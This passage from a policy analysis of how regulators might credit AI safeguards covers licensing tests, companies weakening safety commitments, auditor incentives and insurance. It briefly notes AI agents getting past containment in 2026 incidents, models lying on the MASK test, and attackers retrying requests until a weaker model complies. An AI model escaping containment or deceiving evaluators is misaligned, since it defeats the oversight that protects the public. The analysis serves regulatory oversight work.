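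In the paper's main theorem, Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme like this can admit every compliant provider and deter the rest if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution is the pattern of results that a provider's service would produce over many tests. The set is convex if any blend of two non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant. It is closed, roughly, if a provider exactly on the borderline counts as non-compliant.

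The expected value of a licence to a blend of providers is the average of its values to the parts. If a licence isn't worth the fee to either of two bad providers, it isn't worth the fee to a blend of them. So if the blend meets the standard, the regulator must either admit a bad provider or turn away a good one.

Suppose the standard requires a developer to stop more than 85% of requests for help with cyberattacks and more than 85% of requests about biological weapons. Model X stops 100% of the first and 80% of the second, and model Y does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request at random to X or Y will stop 90% of each type and pass without having improved either model. Because a developer that scored 100 and 85 would also fail, the regulator would have to require the two scores to add up to more than 185 to keep out every failing developer and every blend of two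 of them. That rule would admit a developer that scored 95 on both, but it would reject an honest developer whose single model scored 90 on both and met the standard. Against adaptive attackers, the random blend performs worse than its score, because someone whom one model refuses can ask again until the request reaches the weaker one.

Checklists with a separate pass mark for each item usually fail the convexity condition, and so do standards based on a model's worst category. These are the standards a safety regulator would most naturally write. A single pass mark for the average score satisfies the condition, but it would let a developer offset poor protection against biological weapons with excellent protection against fraud.

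Singh and colleagues tested their licences on image classifiers and simulated fairness rules. In one experiment, they trained two models to identify birds from photographs in which the background was often misleading. The licence of the model that relied less on the background grew to the maximum of 250, while the other model never recovered its entry fee of 15. The experiments did not involve jailbreaks or people trying to cause harm. The licences that gain value over a series of samples assume that those samples are independent, which is not true when attackers adapt. The scheme also assumes that providers act rationally on expected profit, but a developer that overrates its own filters would apply anyway.

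The result still has practical uses. A regulator could charge a substantial nonrefundable fee, keep the reward small in proportion to the test's error rate, and offer a separate credit for each safeguard instead of one large credit for a whole checklist. Each credit would then depend on a single score, which makes the convexity condition easier to meet.

### Whether developers have kept their commitments

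Regulators could avoid much of this work if developers reliably kept their promises. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. The evidence on how developers treat these frameworks does not justify trusting them to follow through.

The newest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced how 710 commitments changed through 12 revisions of frameworks at seven developers. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation from the developer, a reader of the explanation could not have identified 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed whenever the developer mentioned the type of commitment involved. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers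 left 70% of weakened commitments out of their explanations, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

In one example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates", and the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, with language models doing the first pass and the checks, and the study covers what developers wrote, not what they did. Still, a regulator that granted relief because of a commitment might not notice when the developer dropped it. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A credit scheme could easily adopt this rule and suspend relief until someone had reviewed the list.

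In the same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control over its models. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation, which is not a finding by the state, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The index calls companies' stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for their practice, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the grades depend on the panel's judgement, but the changes to the pledges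 are documented.

Gallagher is a critic who writes for the Midas Project, but her *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* includes some of the companies' replies. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the rule did not apply to models designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit. In February 2026, OpenAI classified a coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which critics said should have triggered further safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it meant these safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test.

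Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original framework. He said the framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger would have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Credit would put the same kind of pressure on anyone who assesses safeguards inside a company, since the company would lose its relief after a bad result.

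Verification would not solve everything. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with California's SB 53, and Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that the company follows it, because it requires so little.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external assessment of whether companies comply with their safety frameworks remains limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks and found the commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

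Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the scores were based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that kept its promise without publishing adequate evidence could still score zero. A company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights, so weight security is better judged by an inspector with confidential access than by public scoring.

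### Which safeguards a regulator could credit now

A regulator can most easily give credit for safeguards that an inspector can confirm without predicting what attackers will do. The regulator would need access to the company's records and systems, and should loosen its requirements only modestly.

| Safeguard | What an outsider could establish now | Credit now? |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Who can use the model or its riskiest functions | Yes |
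| Weight security | How many people can copy the weights, and what skilled testers manage to break into | Yes, for the steps taken |
| Internal processes | Whether staff followed the rules for a particular release | Yes, after a moderate audit |
| Misuse monitoring | How many planted accounts staff catch, and how quickly | A little, on a trial basis |
| Removal of dangerous training data | What the model knows with its filters switched off | A little, on a trial basis |
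| Refusal training and filters | How they perform against the attacks that testers tried | No, if credit depends on a claimed failure rate |
| Containment of autonomous agents | How it performed in the situations that testers set up | No |

Regulators can govern access controls and weight security with rules such as "no more than 20 people can copy the weights". A developer that meets the rule has reduced the number of ways a theft could happen, although nobody can say by how much. The regulator should therefore give credit for the restriction, not for a claim that the weights are safe from a well-resourced government.

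It is less clear whether a regulator can test monitoring. Its staff could open accounts, behave like criminals and count how many of the accounts the developer catches. GAO's investigators did something similar, and one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. If a developer caught 45 of 50 planted accounts, the regulator would have a useful estimate of how well the developer's monitoring works, and Reedham would do badly. But the regulator would have to keep the accounts secret from the developer and update them as real criminals changed their methods.

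The removal of dangerous training data is easier to check than a filter, because testers can switch off the filters and question the model directly. But a limited audit can miss abilities that take skill to draw out, so a poor answer may be due to the tester's lack of skill.

Developers would probably most like credit for filters and refusal training, since they already have them and can produce thousands of favourable test results. A regulator could use such tests to spot bad filters, because a filter that fails simple tests is certainly weak. But passing is much less informative than failing, so passing an adversarial test should not earn a developer relief from further adversarial testing.

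The case for refusing credit is clearest for containment, the technical barriers that keep an AI agent within the systems it has permission to use. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents got past containment that their developers relied on. Those developers had good reason to want the barriers to hold and knew more about them than any regulator could.

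## Do competing certifiers lower the standard?

A government without the expertise to judge safeguards may license private certifiers to judge them. But if developers choose and pay those certifiers, and a certificate brings legal relief, a certifier can win customers by being lenient.

### Why leniency sells

Suppose a certificate brings relief worth €8 million to Reedham, the hypothetical developer with weak safeguards. A strict certifier would pass Reedham one time in five, and a lenient one seven times in ten. The lenient certifier is worth €4 million more to Reedham on average (0.5 × €8 million), so Reedham would choose it even at a much higher fee. Castell, the careful developer, would pass either way and picks whichever is cheaper or quicker. The strict certifier therefore loses Reedham's business, and its strictness doesn't help it win Castell's unless customers or courts know which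 certificates are hard to earn.

The threat of losing a government licence keeps a certifier strict only if the licence is worth a lot. If leniency adds €1.5 million a year to profit, and the government has a 5% chance each year of catching it, strictness pays only if the licence is worth more than €30 million (€1.5 million ÷ 0.05). That is fifteen years of profit for a certifier that earns €2 million a year.

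Private certification works in some industries. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their electrical goods. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that UL stays rigorous because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it might burn, so they want reliable testing. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on strangers, such as a company that an AI agent hacks, so a developer's customers have less reason to insist on a strict certifier.

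### Shopping for a good rating

Weil compares certifiers with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers could look for the agency most likely to approve their product. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009), models a market in which each agency gives an unbiased but imperfect rating and the issuer publishes the most favourable one. The published ratings are then too high on average. The bias is larger for more complex products, because honest raters disagree more about them, and it misleads investors who take the published rating at face value.

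AI safeguards are complex products in this sense. Suppose Reedham's filter stops 80% of attacks, the pass mark is 85%, and honest certifiers' estimates vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single certifier would pass the filter 16% of the time. If Reedham hires three and shows the regulator only the best result, the filter passes 40% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chances rise to 31% with one certifier and 67% with three.

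In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Standard & Poor's and Moody's. The two older agencies' ratings became more favourable and predicted defaults less well. Fitch did not grow at random, so other changes in the market may explain part of the decline, but supporters of competing certifiers would hope for the opposite result.

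Regulators could stop developers from hiding bad results by requiring developers to register each certifier before its work begins. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. Neither rule helps if a developer already knows which certifier is lenient and hires only that one.

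### The case for competition

Regulatory markets for AI were proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to choose one but could switch. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency and to invent new methods of checking, some using AI.

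Ball based much of his voluntary scheme on theirs. He adds that competition would curb the tendency of rules to grow more complex and expensive, and that specialist certifiers could serve startups that sell AI agents. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, praised the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, saying that competing verifiers would improve their methods while fixed rules would become outdated.

But competition improves whatever the customer cares about, and a developer wants a certificate that is quick and cheap. If one certifier halves its price by automating its tests and another by skipping half of them, the developer benefits equally. Competition therefore raises quality only if the government holds the standard constant. It might do that for frequent harms such as fraud by comparing the number of incidents among different certifiers' clients. Catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison,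 and a lenient certifier's clients could go many years without one.

Ball's main protection against a race to the bottom is that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal shield. A commission may hesitate to impose that penalty. He also worries that certifiers will recruit from AI companies and that some recruits will still hold shares in them. He suggests requiring staff to sell such shares, barring people with recent industry jobs from certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would deal with employees' financial ties, but the certifier would still depend on fees from the companies it judges.

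Weil objects that policing certifiers takes the expertise that the government lacked in the first place. That is mostly right, although rechecking one audit in five takes fewer people than carrying out all five. Fathom also limits its claim in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which calls for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary schemes "more naturally".

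### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Governments could counter private regulators' incentive to be lenient by paying them directly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways of doing this. It adds private regulators, which choose whether to invest in better detection, to Han and colleagues' model of a race in which developers gain speed by skipping safety precautions.

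A careful regulator, one that invests, catches each unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax regulator catches none. The careful regulator earns 1 unit less before any government payment. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave, and an unsafe company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Regulators and companies both tend to copy peers that earn more.

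Under a "bounty" incentive, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows what a regulator earns when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
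|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties fail because of the companies in the middle row, which start behaving safely when a careful regulator arrives. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit. A bigger bounty wouldn't change that, since the regulator would still never collect it. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to skipping precautions. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment because its companies are safe, and the lax one must return it.

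The vigilant payment g works against such companies if

g > c / (1 − q²),

where c is the extra cost of being careful and q is a lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. With c = 1 and q = 0, the payment must exceed 1. If lax regulators caught half of unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33.

Bova and colleagues simulated a case in which reckless companies move 1.5 times as fast and run a 60% risk of disaster. These figures fall in the race model's middle range, where companies need outside pressure to take precautions. Bounties had almost no effect. Vigilant payments led many regulators to invest, and companies became safer. Some regulators stayed lax because, once companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a lax regulator earns more than a careful one (see the top row of the table). Regulators then relax, and unsafe behaviour eventually returns.

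A government regulator with the same detection rate prevented more unsafe behaviour in this range because it never relaxed. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, because private regulators tended to stop investing in cases where the model counts speed as worth the risk, while the government regulator slowed companies there too. But their main results count only the companies' own losses. They find that overregulation stops being an important concern if the harm to the public is as large as 20% of the benefit of getting new AI sooner. So for catastrophic risks, the market loses much of its advantage over a government regulator.

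The model leaves out certifier shopping because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. But Bova and colleagues expect that, in a free market, companies would pay more to regulators that judged them favourably. A careful regulator would then need a larger payment to make up for the lost income.

Vigilant payments also require the government to be able to discover what private regulators missed. If it noticed only a share m of the misses and lax regulators caught nobody, the payment g would have to exceed 1/m by the same reasoning. A government that noticed a quarter of the misses would have to pay more than 4 units instead of just over 1. An AI safeguard may fail for years before anyone sees the damage, so m could be small.

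### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution.

Over two years, the researchers changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random:

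1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, a step called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants still chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of them broke the limit for particles in smoke. Back-checks showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. These plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

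This study is stronger evidence than the credit-rating studies because the new rules applied to a randomly chosen group of plants. It shows that how auditors are assigned and paid can change both what they report and what firms do. Because the plants received all the changes together, the study can't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get a smaller effect.

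Back-checks would be harder for AI. Two competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams trying to break the same filter may get very different results. A regulator could still repeat the simpler measurements, such as how many employees can copy a model's weights or how many planted criminal accounts a developer's staff catch.

### What the new payment rules leave open

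American legislators have mostly adopted a narrower rule that bans fees that depend on the verdict. California's SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but not link its fee to the result. The final text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, also requires the state to consider conflicts of interest when it writes procedures for suspending IVOs. Each IVO must report yearly on changes to its funding that affect its independence.

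The FRONTIER Act has two tiers:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and pay could not depend on the result. A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.
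- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed IVO, which would judge at least every six months whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department.

Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (October 2026) reports that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Fathom's account of Anthropic's June policy framework mentions pooled funding and protections against shopping for lenient evaluators, but CNA's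 report on the draft bill mentions neither.

Banning result-based fees still leaves certifiers with an incentive to pass clients in order to keep their business. Suppose a certifier charges €1 million a year and typically keeps a client for five years. If it fails a client in the first year and the client leaves, it loses €4 million in future fees, even though its first-year fee did not depend on the verdict. The pressure is greater when clients are few, because a certifier with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act as saying that the Act covers only a "handful of companies".

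| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main check on leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Back-checks, then a bonus for accuracy |
| SB 813 | Developer | Developer | Ban on result-based fees; suspension |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Ban on result-based fees; no shared financial interests |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Rules left to Commerce | Loss of licence |
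| Anthropic's draft | Not reported | Developer may pay | Ban on result-based fees; registration |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through contributions | No direct payment from the developer |

The last row comes from Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which suggests that companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Someone must still govern the fund, and its largest contributors will want a say.

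The FRONTIER Act's rule on licences resembles a vigilant incentive. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to carry out the fix was to blame. This would give IVOs a reason to document the problems they find. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

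The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that, and each would propose its own tests for the department's approval. Hadfield and Clark want this kind of variety, but ratings shopping is also most profitable when it exists.

Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors, State Representative Doug Fiefia said in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said lawmakers want to do this without expanding government. That makes random assignment and back-checks less likely, because a public body would have to run them. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, replied that lawmakers first need to define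 what an audit would measure. He has a point, because a back-check can't expose a lenient auditor unless it measures the same thing the auditor did.

Representative Josh Gottheimer would avoid the problem by having the federal government review the most advanced models itself. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, describes his plan and warns that a shortage of private assessors could delay developers for months. A shortage would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient assessor, but also harder to replace a bad one. The newsletter says the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office examine the assessor market every year, including its capacity and independence.

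### Insurers as certifiers

Weil wants to give the certifier's job to insurers, which lose money when they misjudge a developer. His proposal has four main parts:

1. The government requires AI developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and checks that insurers can pay their claims.
2. Developers remain fully liable for the harm they cause, with no legal shield.
3. Insurers assess each developer, or hire evaluators who answer to them, and charge more when the risk is high or hard to judge.
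4. A major change, such as a new large training run or the release of a model's weights, triggers a fresh assessment.

Suppose Reedham has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss and Castell has a 0.5% chance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, their annual premiums would be $10 million and $2.5 million. Castell's safeguards would save it $7.5 million a year while every public duty stayed in force. That is several times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of compliance for a large model. An insurer that charged Reedham the lower premium would lose $7.5 million a year on average, but a lenient certifier would lose nothing directly.

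A blog post from LawAI argues that insurers also have reason to reduce risk after they sell a policy, since each accident they prevent saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that record how people drive.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more doubtful. It says insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the clients' risk controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify clients' security, so they charged for the risk without reducing it. Weil also cites cyber insurance, to show that insurers can cover a new risk before they have much data. Both may be right, but a scheme that replaces certifiers needs insurers to inspect as well as set prices. CSIS is describing insurance for the many companies that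 use AI, however. A law that covered a few developers could give insurers the right to inspect them, which would remove much of this obstacle.

Weil accepts that insurance would work poorly for the worst harms. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe means an expected loss of $20 million a year. But an insurer with $2 billion of capital can lose only $2 billion before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, and its premium need not reflect more than that. Weil would add public oversight of these risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and make them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

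Weil also argues that measures against insurable losses, such as better monitoring and containment, would reduce catastrophic risk. That is plausible for measures that prevent the theft of model weights, but injury rates at BP's refineries were falling before the Texas City explosion. An insurer could likewise mistake a good record on ordinary claims for evidence that catastrophic risk is low.

Trout (2024) offers another answer, a compulsory federal insurance programme that would cover AI disasters and charge developers according to the risk they create. The government would set the price directly instead of relying on private insurers to pass on the incentive. It would need the expertise to judge each developer, a requirement Weil's scheme tries to avoid, and it would face political pressure to charge too little. Trout notes that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

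### Competition between governments

States could also compete by offering easier certificates, but this would do much damage only if other states honoured them. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, as long as they satisfy California's rules. This would spare companies duplicate work without lowering California's standard, provided the agency checks that the audits comply.

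A single federal standard would prevent states from undercutting one another, but it could also stop them from being stricter. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package of bills containing the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The package would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws too. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

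At the December discussion, Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" and said that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. Schruers argued that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would end undercutting without lowering the standard in the strictest states. A weak national standard would lower it in those states, and companies that wanted the national standard weakened further would need to persuade only Congress and one federal department.

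As of September, the FRONTIER Act had not received a committee hearing. Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, so California and Connecticut will probably approve their first certifiers under separate rules.
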